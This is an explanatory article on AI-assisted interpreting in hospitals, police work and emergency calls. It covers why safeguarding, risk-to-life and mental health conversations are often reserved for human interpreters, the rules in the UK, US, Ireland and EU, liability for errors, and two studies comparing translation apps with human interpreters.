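# Why safeguarding and emergency conversations are reserved for human interpreters

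## AI-assisted interpreting and the conversations kept for humans

AI-assisted interpreting is the use of software to do some or all of the interpreting in a live conversation, or to support a human interpreter. Hospitals, police forces, social services and emergency call centres use it, but much official guidance still calls for a qualified human interpreter when the conversation concerns abuse, danger to life or a mental health crisis. Officials describe people who speak little or no English as having limited English proficiency. The UK has about 1 million of them, according to NHS England's *Improvement framework community language translation and interpreting services*. *Evaluating LingualAI*, a study of a translation app, gives a US figure of about 25 million, which includes everyone who speaks English less than "very well".

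A hypothetical case shows how the rule works and how it can delay care. A Romanian couple bring their two-year-old daughter to an emergency department at ten at night. She has had a fall, has vomited twice and is drowsy. The nurse has a tablet with a translation app, which the hospital lets staff use to ask who wants water or to point out the toilets. Hospital policy requires a qualified interpreter for asking how the child hurt her head, because the answer bears on whether she needs a scan and whether she is safe at home, which staff ask about every injured toddler. The telephone interpreting line has nobody free for forty minutes. An uncle in the waiting room speaks good English and offers to help. The nurse can wait with a drowsy child, break the rule by using the tablet, or rely on the uncle, who may have been in the room when she fell.

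### How machine interpreting works

The tablet does machine interpreting, which turns speech in one language into speech or text in another with no human interpreter. In *Bridging the Usability Gap*, Fantinuoli (2026) identifies two features that distinguish this from tasks such as film dubbing. People use the output immediately, with no chance to revise it, and they do so in a live exchange where they take turns and have roles. The software can work consecutively, waiting until the speaker finishes a sentence or turn, or simultaneously, while the speaker is still talking.

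Most commercial systems have been chains of separate programs, as Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, explains. In the invented case the chain would run like this:

1. The microphone captures the mother's voice, along with the trolley in the corridor and the child in the next bay.
2. Speech recognition turns the sound into written Romanian.
3. Machine translation turns the written Romanian into written English.
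4. Speech synthesis reads the English aloud, unless the nurse prefers to read it on the screen.

Each program works only from what the previous one passed on. Suppose the nurse asks whether the girl cried after the fall, because silence might mean that she lost consciousness. The mother answers "n-a plâns" (she did not cry), which differs by one consonant from "a plâns" (she cried). If the trolley rattles past and the recogniser drops the "n", the translation program receives a correct Romanian sentence and produces a correct English one, but with the opposite of the mother's meaning. *Listening or Reading?* (2025), a study of speech translation models, identifies the translation step's inability to correct transcription errors as a basic weakness of the chain. A translation program with enough context might sometimes guess that a word is missing, but here the wrong sentence is as plausible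 as the right one.

Engineers have met the same problem in related products. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper about a telephone assistant for patients, describes how speech recognition can turn the Spanish "sí" (yes) into the letter C, "sea" or "see", which can lead to a wrong clinical confirmation. *Beyond WER* (2026) covers software that writes up doctors' consultations, which also starts with speech recognition. It lists flipped negations and wrong numbers or units among the errors to look for when noise interferes. It also warns that the standard score, the share of words the recogniser gets wrong, can hide a dangerous change of meaning, because one lost negation in two hundred words is an error rate of only half a percent.

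People describing an assault or a dying relative seldom speak in finished sentences, and hesitation also causes problems for speech translation systems. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) tested systems on speech full of "um" and false starts. Three failures dominated across languages and models: output in the wrong language, missing content and deletion.

Speech-to-speech models replace the separate steps with a single model that takes in sound and produces speech in the other language. In principle, this lets the model use emphasis, pauses and tone that a transcript leaves out. Some direct models produce text instead of speech. *Babelfish* (2026), for example, translates speech between English and Chinese in pieces of 320 milliseconds, and after each piece it either adds words to the translation or waits for more speech.

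It is less clear how much such models gain from the sound itself. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), researchers erased acoustic information inside general speech models. On a collection of natural speech, one model's score fell by 18.0% and another's by only 3.1%, which suggests the second relied mainly on the words. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) compared chains with single models across ten language pairs. The best and worst designs differed by more than 30% in how natural the voice sounded and how well it preserved the speaker's own, but by only a few points in translation quality. Most of the test recordings were of people reading aloud, so the comparison provides little evidence about how these systems handle frightened speech.

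Whichever design is used, the speaker is badly placed to notice a mistake. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 English speakers who knew no Portuguese read out requests, half of them about health, which four systems translated into Portuguese. The speakers rated how usable each translation was, then rated it again after learning how a bilingual checker had scored it and which questions about it a Portuguese reader had got wrong. Ratings fell in every group. They fell by 0.19 on a five-point scale among white Americans and by 0.40 among Hindi speakers, who had also received poorer translations. In the end the speakers judged only around half of the exchanges usable.

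### What a qualified interpreter does, and who is there instead

A qualified interpreter has had their language skills tested, has trained as an interpreter, and works under a code of conduct, but the required standard varies a good deal. NHS England wants the minimum to be a level 3 qualification, roughly the standard of a school-leaving exam. It also wants to set criteria for using interpreters with degree-level or higher qualifications in critical situations, such as emergencies that require informed consent. In the US, *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) counted anyone with verified fluency in both languages and a four-week course as qualified.

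Part of an interpreter's job is to translate accurately. Feinberg and colleagues recorded a case in which "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning". They coded the error as clinically significant, meaning that it could change the diagnosis, the treatment or what the patient does. But much of the job is dealing with words that are unclear. An interpreter who half caught "n-a plâns" would ask the mother to repeat it and tell the nurse why. Fantinuoli lists such moves (signalling doubt, asking for clarification, flagging a mishearing) and finds no equivalent in current systems, which usually respond to unclear input with the most probable output and don't indicate that it is a guess.

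How a person speaks matters as well as what they say. INforMHAA's *Part 7. Types of interpreting* (2024) is guidance for the professionals in England who assess whether someone needs detention under the Mental Health Act. It explains that skilled interpreters convey pauses, hesitations, emphasis and affect, because how a person communicates helps the assessor understand their state of mind. INforMHAA's *Part 13. Governance, Accountability and Safeguarding* (2024) advises assessors to brief the interpreter beforehand about odd remarks or signs of hallucination. An interpreter who expects disjointed speech is less likely to tidy it up.

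Interpreters work in person, by telephone or by video. In person, they can see faces, gestures and who glances at whom before answering. By telephone, they can only hear voices, but nobody has to travel. Video lets them see some of what they would see in person, if the equipment works. Nottingham's hospital trust, a case study in NHS England's framework, plans to prioritise face-to-face interpreting for higher-risk encounters and use the telephone for more routine appointments.

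All of this assumes that an interpreter is available. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) attributes patchy provision to cost, scheduling delays and staff shortages. Without a professional, patients usually have an ad hoc interpreter (a relative, a friend or an untrained member of staff) or none. In a UK review, cited by NHS England, of the care of recent migrant women whose babies had died, the records showed no professional interpreting in 73% of cases and no interpreting of any kind in 50%. The English health service spends around £75.5 million a year on translation and interpreting, against an estimated need of £250 million to £300 million.

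Hospitals are looking to software partly for this reason. St James's in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in a year and is now exploring technological alternatives (Carlow Nationalist, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, 2026). Monash Health in Melbourne, where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, is trying out live AI translation in 10 languages (Lagonsin, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*, 2026).

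### Reserved conversations and the four arrangements

A reserved conversation is one that a human must interpret under a rule or guideline. How binding the rule is depends on the country and the service, but three kinds of conversation are often reserved.

Safeguarding is the work of protecting children and vulnerable adults from abuse, neglect and exploitation. A midwife who asks a pregnant woman in private whether her partner hurts her is having a safeguarding conversation. The choice of interpreter can determine whether she answers. NHS England warns that patients may be unable to disclose abuse when a family member interprets.

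In a risk-to-life conversation, a misunderstanding or a delay could kill someone. For example, if a man rings the emergency number because his wife has collapsed, the call handler must find out whether she is breathing and talk him through chest compressions. *Cross Cultural Communication and Language Support Standards for Maternity Care*, from NRPSI, the UK's register of public service interpreters, discourages the routine use of family members as interpreters but makes an exception for life-threatening emergencies.

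Mental health conversations include therapy, crisis calls and formal assessments. A psychiatrist who asks a patient about the voices he hears needs to know whether a muddled answer came from the patient or from the interpreting. This category overlaps with risk to life, since a suicide risk assessment belongs to both.

LanguageLine's *AI interpreting understanding the complexity spectrum* lists emergency medical response, mental health crises and child protection among the calls for which human interpreters are essential. LanguageLine sells interpreting, so it has an interest in which calls are reserved for humans. Kokorelias and colleagues, who are academics, also reserve mental health and other emotionally sensitive conversations for professional interpreters.

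"Using AI" in such a conversation can mean quite different things, and it helps to keep four arrangements apart:

- Human only. A qualified interpreter does all the interpreting without software.
- Human helped by software. The interpreter does the interpreting while the software supplies, for example, a live transcript. In Ding's experiment every interpreter worked on four texts, two with such support and two without it.
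- Machine until a human joins. This is interim machine use, and it ends in a handover, when the interpreter takes over the conversation. The nurse could ask through the tablet whether the girl blacked out, send her for a scan, and leave the question of how she fell until the interpreter is on the line.
- Machine only. No human interpreter joins at any point.

LanguageLine also describes calls of moderate difficulty in which the machine starts and a professional interpreter steps in when there is uncertainty. This handover works only if a person or the system notices the uncertainty.

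The same questions arise for signed languages. Fantinuoli limits his definition of machine interpreting to spoken languages but acknowledges that it can extend to signed ones. A Deaf patient in crisis at ten at night may also have to wait for an interpreter.

### The two cases in brief

One reason to reserve these conversations for human interpreters is that AI can make serious errors that nobody in the room can detect. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, imagines a patient whose idiom for chest tightness is translated as "discomfort" when "pressure" was meant, so the clinician delays further tests. The English is fluent, so nothing prompts the clinician to question it. Tone and context may also be lost, and these can be a large part of the evidence in a disclosure of abuse or a psychiatric assessment. Patients can complain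 to the register about a registered interpreter's mistake, but Kokorelias and colleagues note that responsibility for software errors remains unclear and could involve the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator.

One argument against reserving these conversations for human interpreters is that requiring a qualified interpreter does not make one available. *Evaluating LingualAI* reports that access is often poorest in rural areas and in time-sensitive encounters. Feinberg and colleagues found clinically significant errors in the human interpreters' versions too, though far fewer than in the app's. In a small language community, the interpreter may know the patient's family, and NHS England lists worries about confidentiality among the reasons people miss or cancel appointments. Lopez Vera points out that apps raise privacy problems of their own, since they may send the conversation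 to a company's servers. The software is also improving. The strongest system in Ding's tests reached the upper human range for meaning on a prepared speech, though no system came near the better interpreters on an unscripted interview. In the Irish Times column *Lost in translation*, Emerson (2026) concludes optimistically that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places.

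## Rules, professional guidance and who answers for an error

When a conversation is reserved for a human interpreter, it is usually because an employer has decided so. The hospital policy in the toddler's case goes further than NHS England's framework, which has no list of conversations that a human must interpret. American federal health law has no such list either, though it comes closer. A few binding duties exist, and lawmakers wrote most of them before anyone could hold a conversation through a tablet. Official guidance is more extensive, but managers can choose whether to follow it. Interpreters and their suppliers have also written standards for themselves.

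### England

NHS bodies have a legal duty to communicate in ways that patients can understand. NHS England bases this duty on the Equality Act 2010 and the NHS Act 2006, and sets out the result services must achieve but not who or what should interpret. NRPSI's *NHS Sourcing of Interpreting and Translation Services, including Draft Standards* (2025) argues that the Equality Act also creates a right to an interpreter, because its ban on race discrimination implicitly covers language. NRPSI campaigns for the interpreters on its register, and the Act can be read in other ways. A trust (the body that runs NHS hospitals in an area) could argue that it meets the duty as long as the interpreting is accurate, whether a person or an app does it.

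The police work under a tighter rule. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, as NRPSI explains, officers may not interview a suspect who needs language help until they have arranged for a suitably qualified and independent person to interpret. Because the rule requires a person rather than an app, it comes close to reserving these interviews for human interpreters. But it protects suspects under questioning, not a pregnant woman whose midwife asks about violence at home.

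The main national text for patients is NHS England's framework of May 2025, which is guidance. It describes AI translation apps as already widely used across the NHS and warns about their accuracy, but doesn't forbid them. It advises trusts to note the "risks and liability issues" and to use AI for interpreting only under a clearly defined trust policy and a risk assessment. Older guidance for commissioners, the officials who buy services for GP practices, advises them to avoid tools such as Google Translate because nobody can vouch for the quality. The framework supplements that advice without replacing it, so a GP and a hospital nurse in the same town may be following different instructions.

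The framework comes closest to reserving conversations for human interpreters in a tip attached to a case study on maternity care. The tip advises services to guarantee formal interpreters in "all critical healthcare discussions". It gives surgical consent and ultrasound appointments as examples of where interpreting was crucial, and leaves each service to decide what else is critical.

NHS England promised firmer guidance in a policy briefing on AI interpreting, to be written by its national teams. The briefing was to explain when AI is suitable and when staff should ring a telephone interpreter instead, which tools are reliable for which languages, and who carries responsibility and indemnity. It does not appear to have been published yet. Guidance for deaf patients is further off, because the framework leaves out British Sign Language. In a written answer in January 2026, the health minister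 Zubir Ahmed said the department knew of several emerging AI products for translating into British Sign Language (*Department of Health and Social Care*, 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament).

Without a national position, everything depends on local policy, and few trusts had one when researchers last counted. Between August and November 2023 the University of Surrey's Centre for Translation Studies, for *Translation Services and Technologies in the NHS* (2025), sent freedom-of-information requests to all 210 trusts in England. It got 187 replies:

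| What the trust reported | Trusts | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| A formal policy on machine translation | 28 | 15% |
| A completed risk assessment | 9 | 5% |
| Any staff training in its use | 8 | 4% |
| A line of accountability if it caused harm | 37 | 20% |

The lines of accountability were general ones, such as incident reporting or the complaints team, and none mentioned machine translation.

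The researchers compare the 28 policies with 141 trusts (75%) that use machine translation, but they counted any trust whose website had some form of it. This is a little unfair to the trusts, because a website's translation button has little to do with what a nurse does at the bedside. Asked directly whether they used machine translation in any way, only 47 trusts (25%) answered yes. That figure may be too low, because a trust can't report what its staff do on their own phones. All the answers predate the framework, and some trusts may have written a policy since.

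A companion review of more than 100 sources covered observed uses of machine translation by NHS staff, including in vaccination campaigns and consultations. None of these uses had clear guidance on who was accountable, according to *Use of AI for Multilingual Communication in Public Services* (do Carmo, 2025). The reasons for using it included tight budgets, trouble scheduling interpreters and little awareness of the alternatives. The review also refers to reports of deaths, serious injuries and surgery without proper consent where machine translation had supported communication badly, but its summary does not separate the software's contribution from the other failures in those cases.

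### The United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination by national origin in healthcare, including against people with limited English proficiency. Its regulations are binding on the services they cover. Nguyen (2026) explains in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* that a hospital must offer a qualified interpreter. This person must have demonstrated proficiency in English and the other language and follow accepted interpreting ethics, including confidentiality. Nguyen, a lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, which advises businesses, thinks the framework neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes AI.

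The regulations do allow machine translation, but a qualified human must review the result if any of these conditions holds:

- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source material is complex, non-literal or technical.

A question about how a drowsy toddler hit her head meets the second condition at least.

The review seems hard to apply to speech. A translator can correct a discharge letter before the patient reads it, but in a live conversation the patient hears each sentence as soon as the software produces it. A reviewer would have to listen in and know both languages, and the hospital would then already have an interpreter on the line. The rule could be read strictly, as reserving nearly every serious clinical conversation for a human, or more narrowly, as covering texts and barely applying to speech. The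 regulations' definition of machine translation doesn't settle this. It describes the technology as text-based, sometimes with audio input or output, which fits the chain of programs on the nurse's tablet better than it fits a speech-to-speech model.

In May 2024 the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services declined to require human review of all machine translation, or to make hospitals tell patients when they use it. That December, the office wrote to providers that human review could wait in an emergency if it happened "as soon as practicable", and that they should warn patients that a machine-translated document may contain errors.

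The December letter is about documents, but a similar logic applies to interim machine use. The value of a late check depends on what has happened in the meantime. An interpreter who finds a mistake in a leaflet an hour later can still ring the patient, but discovering that "she cried" should have been "she did not cry" may come too late if the child has gone home without a scan.

In an emergency with an imminent threat to safety, the regulations similarly let a hospital rely on an accompanying adult, such as an uncle, while it finds a qualified interpreter. The interpreter must then confirm or supplement what the adult passed on.

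Some states have added their own rules, mostly about disclosure. Nguyen reports that Texas requires providers to disclose AI used in relation to treatment, and that California requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. A California bill, AB 1242, would settle for that state a question the federal text leaves open, by excluding AI without human review from the definitions of "qualified interpreter" and "qualified translator". The bill was before the state Senate in May 2026.

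Section 1557 did not change when federal language policy shifted in 2025. In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the country's official language and revoked a 2000 order on access to services for people with limited English proficiency. The Justice Department's July 2025 guidance on the order encouraged agencies to cut back non-essential multilingual services and to consider AI and machine translation where they still needed to communicate in other languages. An executive order cannot repeal an Act of Congress or, by itself, rewrite the regulations made under one. Nguyen, writing fourteen months after the order, still describes the Section 1557 duties as the primary federal framework. The new policy is more likely to affect enforcement of those duties and federal agencies' own purchasing than the duties themselves.

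### Ireland and the EU

In July 2026 HIQA, the state body that sets standards for health and social care in Ireland, published the country's first national guidance on AI in those services. HIQA presents accountability as the foundation of responsible use. It gives administrative work, scan analysis and predicting medical outcomes as examples of what AI can do, but its announcement doesn't mention translation.

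A translation app would still have to meet the general conditions in HIQA's *Draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which went out for consultation that January. Staff should use only tools that their service has authorised and supplied, so an Irish nurse could not use a personal phone. Services should keep an audit trail so that they can trace a tool's outputs. Anyone dealing directly with an AI tool should have the option of switching to a human; the draft's example is a chatbot, but a patient using a translation app on a tablet is in much the same position. These conditions apply whatever the conversation is about, so they would not stop an authorised app that met them all from interpreting a disclosure of abuse.

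The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes some uses of AI in emergency calls as high-risk. Its list covers AI intended to evaluate and classify such calls, to dispatch emergency services or set their priority, or to triage emergency patients. This entry does not mention translation, so software that only translates the caller's words and leaves the call handler to judge the urgency seems to fall outside it. The Act's preamble supports this reading, because it gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that can be exempt from the high-risk rules. A product that also flagged calls as urgent would probably be covered.

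This distinction is odd, because a machine that turns "he isn't breathing" into "he is breathing" determines the call's priority just as a faulty classifier would. The preamble justifies exempting preparatory work on the grounds that its possible impact is very low, which is hard to believe of an emergency call.

The start date is also uncertain. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied its high-risk duties to these uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, so the date depends on the package's final form. HIQA notes that the Irish bill to implement the Act, which passed the upper house in July 2026, aims to do so without adding national requirements.

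### What interpreters and suppliers recommend

The SAFE-AI Task Force, a largely North American group, brings together interpreters, interpreting companies, technology suppliers and researchers. In 2024 it published four principles for AI in interpreting: the autonomy of the people who use it, their safety and wellbeing, openness about how good the AI is, and accountability for errors and harm. In 2025 it added a toolkit for organisations assessing AI interpreting products. Neither is binding. Many of the people involved make their living from interpreting, by humans or by software, so the group has more reason to favour careful adoption than replacing interpreters or keeping software out.

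Buyers are more likely to come across a supplier's own advice. LanguageLine, which is developing AI products alongside its human interpreting, considers AI suitable for booking an appointment or confirming an order. It puts explaining insurance benefits and sorting out a bill in a middle group, where a human should be able to step in, and includes legal consultations among the calls that need a human throughout. LanguageLine offers no test results to support these boundaries, and it expects its position to change as the technology matures.

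One of its invented examples shows how hard the sorting is. A Spanish-speaking caller reports that her father hasn't eaten much and seems a little tired. Software translates this accurately, and the care team hears a minor complaint. An interpreter might notice the hesitation in her voice and convey it in English, which could lead the clinician to ask whether he is confused or hard to wake. In practice, someone has to choose between software and an interpreter before the conversation starts, but the conversation itself often reveals how serious the situation is.

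The supplier LanguageLine lists "Does the patient have a history of anaphylaxis?" among its high-risk examples, since a wrong answer about a severe allergy can kill. According to procurement documents described by the Irish news site Echo Live, St James's Hospital in Dublin wants software for short appointments in which patients answer quick questions about their medical histories, and for staff who urgently need to make themselves understood. Because allergies are a routine part of a medical history, the hospital's plan could easily give a machine a question that LanguageLine would reserve for a human interpreter.

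### The argument from accountability

An interpreter on NRPSI's register has agreed to follow a code of conduct. If a patient or doctor complains, an independent committee investigates, and a disciplinary committee can hear the case. These committees work separately from the register's staff and include judges, magistrates, barristers, solicitors and experienced interpreters. NRPSI's reason for these arrangements is that the interpreter is the only person present who understands what both sides are saying. Neither the doctor nor the patient can check the interpreting as it happens, so both have to rely on exams, training and registration beforehand and the threat of consequences afterwards.

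Software is not bound by a professional code and has no registration to lose, so the people and organisations around it have to answer for its mistakes. In England, this will usually be the NHS organisation that treated the patient. NHS Resolution, which indemnifies the NHS against negligence claims, thinks claims over AI are far more likely to target that organisation than the developer. Drawing on a legal statement by a UK expert group, the law firm Clyde & Co concludes in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) that trusts using AI have a non-delegable duty of care. This means that a trust remains responsible for the patient's care even when it hands part of the work to somebody else.

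In a written answer to the House of Lords in June 2026, the government said that clinicians remain responsible for decisions about care and must use their own judgement with AI tools (UK Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). It expected several parties to share responsibility after an incident, depending on the circumstances. According to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, has objected that doctors should not automatically be liable for a tool that someone else developed, supplied or installed.

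Courts will judge the clinician mainly by the Bolam test, which both NHS Resolution and Clyde & Co expect to carry over to AI. Under that test, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted the same way, provided their view is logically defensible. Guidance could therefore affect a negligence case even when it isn't legally binding. NHS England's framework doesn't make it unlawful to ask about a child's injury through a translation app. But a nurse who did so against trust policy, and despite national warnings about accuracy, might struggle to find colleagues who would testify that they would have done the same. Such colleagues would be easier to find if the interpreting line had nobody free for forty minutes and the child was getting worse.

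None of these bodies was writing about translation, and their advice fits it badly in one respect. NHS Resolution tells clinicians always to check the result of an AI process before making a clinical decision, as they would check any other test. A radiologist can look again at a scan that software has flagged, but a nurse who speaks no Romanian can't compare the English translation with what the mother said. The nurse can catch some mistakes by rephrasing the question or asking the mother to nod or point. These methods won't reliably catch a mistranslation that fits the situation, so the clinician is responsible for a check they can't properly carry out.

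The nurse can't check a human interpreter either. The case for using a registered interpreter is that they have been tested and can be disciplined. In principle, a machine could also be independently tested in each language and withdrawn from use by a regulator. The policy briefing that NHS England promised was meant to provide part of this.

### Unregistered interpreters and liability by contract

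Many human interpreters, however, have no such accountability. In the UK registration is voluntary, and anyone may use the title of public service interpreter. NRPSI describes an agency advertisement from October 2023 that offered an interpreter £14 to question and score a candidate for an in-house post at a large NHS hospital. NRPSI could see no required qualification for either the assessor or the candidate. That same month the health minister Neil O'Brien confirmed, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament (*NHS*, 2023), that the department issued no guidance to trusts on interpreters' qualifications or registration. NHS England has since advised trusts to write both into their contracts with suppliers.

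The Irish Labour Party's *Unregulated interpretation puts lives at risk* (2026) says the state has still not acted on a 2008 government report that recommended regulation. Labour is calling for a statutory register and objects to the assumption that any bilingual person can interpret competently.

This reply considerably weakens the accountability argument for using humans in general, but not the argument for using registered interpreters. The uncle in the waiting room has no code of conduct, no training and possibly something to hide, and no committee will hear a complaint about him. An unregistered agency interpreter is partly accountable, because the agency can stop sending them work, but they can sign up with another. If a hospital excludes the tablet because it wants accountability, it should require registration and exclude the uncle just as firmly.

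The other reply is that a contract can settle who pays. NHS Resolution recommends that trusts should require suppliers to hold enough indemnity cover and should agree a clear route for recovering money after a claim. A trust that doesn't may carry more of the liability itself. Product liability law offers another route against a manufacturer, though it may not cover harm that takes years to show. If the nurse uses a personal phone without approval to question the mother in the course of treating the child, the scheme still indemnifies a negligence claim, though it won't pay to defend a criminal charge of gross negligence.

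So a patient injured by a machine's mistake may be at least as able to get compensation as one injured by a human's. The patient might even have better evidence. NHS Resolution advises organisations to record which tool and version they used, and software can store a transcript of every word, whereas a telephone interpreter's mistake may leave no evidence unless somebody recorded the call. But storing a woman's account of abuse creates other dangers, particularly if her partner could access it.

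Compensation is only part of accountability, and a contract cannot undo some of the consequences of a bad translation. One example is the American criminal case *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), which began in 2017 when a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke little English, and questioned him through Google Translate. When the trooper asked for permission to search the car, the software produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?". The trooper searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

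A federal judge refused to let prosecutors use the drugs as evidence because the government had not shown that Cruz-Zamora understood what the trooper was asking and freely agreed to it. Prosecutors also argued that the trooper had relied on the translation in good faith, which can sometimes save evidence from an unlawful search. The judge did not think it reasonable to rely on Google Translate for this purpose, and an indemnity from a supplier could not have made the evidence usable.

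The case is one trial court's decision about 2017 software under American search law, and a court today might find it reasonable to rely on a better system. A human interpreter could also have mistranslated the question, but the trooper would then have had a stronger argument that he acted reasonably, because he would have relied on someone whose job was to translate accurately. The court could also review what each man had said because there was a video of the stop. If a social worker takes a child's first account of abuse through an app and keeps no recording, a court may have no way to establish what the child said.

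## Controlled comparisons of machine and human interpreting

The judge in Kansas considered a single mistranslated question, but a hospital deciding when staff may use translation software needs to know how often software and human interpreters each make such mistakes. Researchers can measure this by giving both the same speech and having people who know the languages check both interpretations. Two American medical studies did this in 2026. In one, an app conveyed meaning nearly as well as certified interpreters. In the other, an app made seven times as many clinically significant errors as trained interpreters. The studies used different software, languages and scoring methods, all of which affect how far the results apply to conversations reserved for human interpreters.

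### LingualAI and the non-inferiority test

*Evaluating LingualAI* describes an app that the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston built and tested. The app is a chain of programs like the one on the nurse's tablet, plus a step that refines the transcript using the earlier dialogue and a medical vocabulary. The researchers wrote scripts for three ear, nose and throat appointments, with 18 lines for the clinician in English and 15 for the patient in Spanish. Two pairs of native speakers acted them out. The app translated both recordings of each line, and two certified medical interpreters each translated the whole set. Nine bilingual clinicians listened to the unlabeled translations in random order and scored them from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities.

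The researchers wanted to know whether the app was non-inferior to the interpreters, meaning that it was not worse by more than a small amount. An ordinary comparison can't establish this. If it finds no clear difference between human and machine, they may be equally good, or the sample may have been too small to reveal the difference. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the machine:

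1. The researchers choose a margin in advance, which is the largest gap they would accept. Here it was 0.30 points.
2. They calculate the average human lead for each quality.
3. They calculate a confidence interval around that average, which is the range of true gaps that would fit the data reasonably well.
4. The machine passes only if the top of that range is below the margin.

| Quality | Average human lead | Top of the range | Result |
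|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Pass |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Pass |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Pass |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | Fail |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | Fail |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | Fail |
| Pacing | 0.40 | 0.55 | Fail |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | Fail |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | Fail |
| Rhythm and intonation | 0.59 | 0.81 | Fail |
| Clinical confidence | 0.61 | 0.84 | Fail |
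| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | Fail |

The rule is strict enough that the app fails on vocabulary even though the average gap of 0.18 is well inside the margin. The data are also compatible with a gap of 0.32, which is outside the margin.

The app passed on three qualities that largely determine whether a clinician gets the facts, and the researchers conclude that it could supplement interpreters when they are scarce. In ordinary paired tests, the interpreters still scored significantly higher for both meaning and completeness, although a second analysis found the difference in meaning to be borderline. The app passed despite these lower scores because the interpreters' lead was within the margin.

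The size of the margin is a matter of judgement. The researchers based theirs on a statistical rule of thumb, earlier studies, and the bilingual clinicians' view that a shift of 0.30 would begin to affect clinical confidence without changing the literal meaning. When they tried a stricter margin of 0.20 on the first two scripts, the app passed only on terminology.

An average can also hide a rare but serious mistake. Suppose the app reversed the line "she did not cry", and the raters scored that line 1 out of 5 but gave every other line full marks. The app's average over 33 lines would fall by only 0.12, about the same as the gap the study found for meaning. Nothing suggests that LingualAI made such a mistake. The researchers report that most of its remaining errors were in delivery, such as misplaced pauses in a question about nasal rinses. But their main results are average scores, and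 someone deciding whether to trust the app with a child's injury needs to know how many errors could have caused harm.

The raters often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had not trained them to score alike because they wanted first impressions. Only four people rated the third script, partly because the others were tired. At least three-quarters of the scores for meaning were 5 out of 5. These scores may be fair, since the scripts were short and the speakers clear. But so many top scores make the test easier to pass, because a tired rater who gives both versions a 5 narrows the measured gap even if one is worse.

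The raters may also have guessed which versions came from the app, because it always used the same synthetic voice. The researchers argue that this would have lowered the app's scores, so its true performance on meaning may be slightly better than it looks. This seems reasonable, but the large gaps in fluency and clinical confidence may then also partly reflect a dislike of robotic speech, which a better voice could fix without improving the translation.

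The app's shortfalls in vocabulary and cultural appropriateness appeared mainly in the patient's lines, where a disclosure of abuse would occur. The app also took an average of 9.7 seconds to deliver each message. The researchers think this is short enough to pass for a normal pause, but a mother explaining how her daughter fell would find it a long silence after every turn. The app's low cost is a clearer advantage. Ten minutes of conversation cost three or four cents through the app and between $6.90 and $10.60 through a telephone or video interpreter.

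### Google Translate and trained interpreters

Feinberg and colleagues at Georgia State University used the speech of real doctors instead of scripts. They took 14 passages, averaging 78.5 words, from recordings of outpatient appointments and left in the hesitations and changes of direction. In one long sentence, a doctor suggests that a patient's leg pain might come from a cyst, mentions a scan for clots, doubts that it is an infection and moves on to swelling.

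Google Translate's voice mode and human interpreters, one for each language, translated the passages into six languages, producing 84 machine translations and 84 human ones. Professional translators who had not seen the originals translated them all back into English. Two researchers looked for differences from what the doctor had said. A clinician with 25 years' experience, who did not know which versions came from the app, then decided which errors were clinically significant.

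| Language | App: passages with a clinically significant error, out of 14 | Interpreter: the same, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

33.3% of the app's translations and 4.8% of the interpreters' contained a clinically significant error. The app's rate was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese, which the researchers class as common languages, and 42.9% in the four less common ones. The app often left things out or got the names of medicines wrong, and sometimes reversed the doctor's meaning.

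Three of the interpreters' four errors came from the Amharic interpreter, who also made nine linguistic errors to the app's six. The researchers warn against generalising from one person. Still, the accuracy of an Amharic-speaking patient's interpreting would depend on the interpreter available, not on the average of all six. The interpreters had taken a four-week course but none had national certification, so a test of more highly qualified interpreters might show a wider gap.

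The paper gives two different sets of statistics for these results. For linguistic errors, the chi-square statistic, which is larger when a difference is harder to put down to chance, is 19.78 in the abstract and 7.12 in the results. For clinically significant errors, it is 45.07 in the abstract and 24.00 in the results. The counts show which set is right. The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores passages that both sides got right or both got wrong. If the app alone was wrong on *b* passages and the interpreter alone on *c*, the statistic is

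(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

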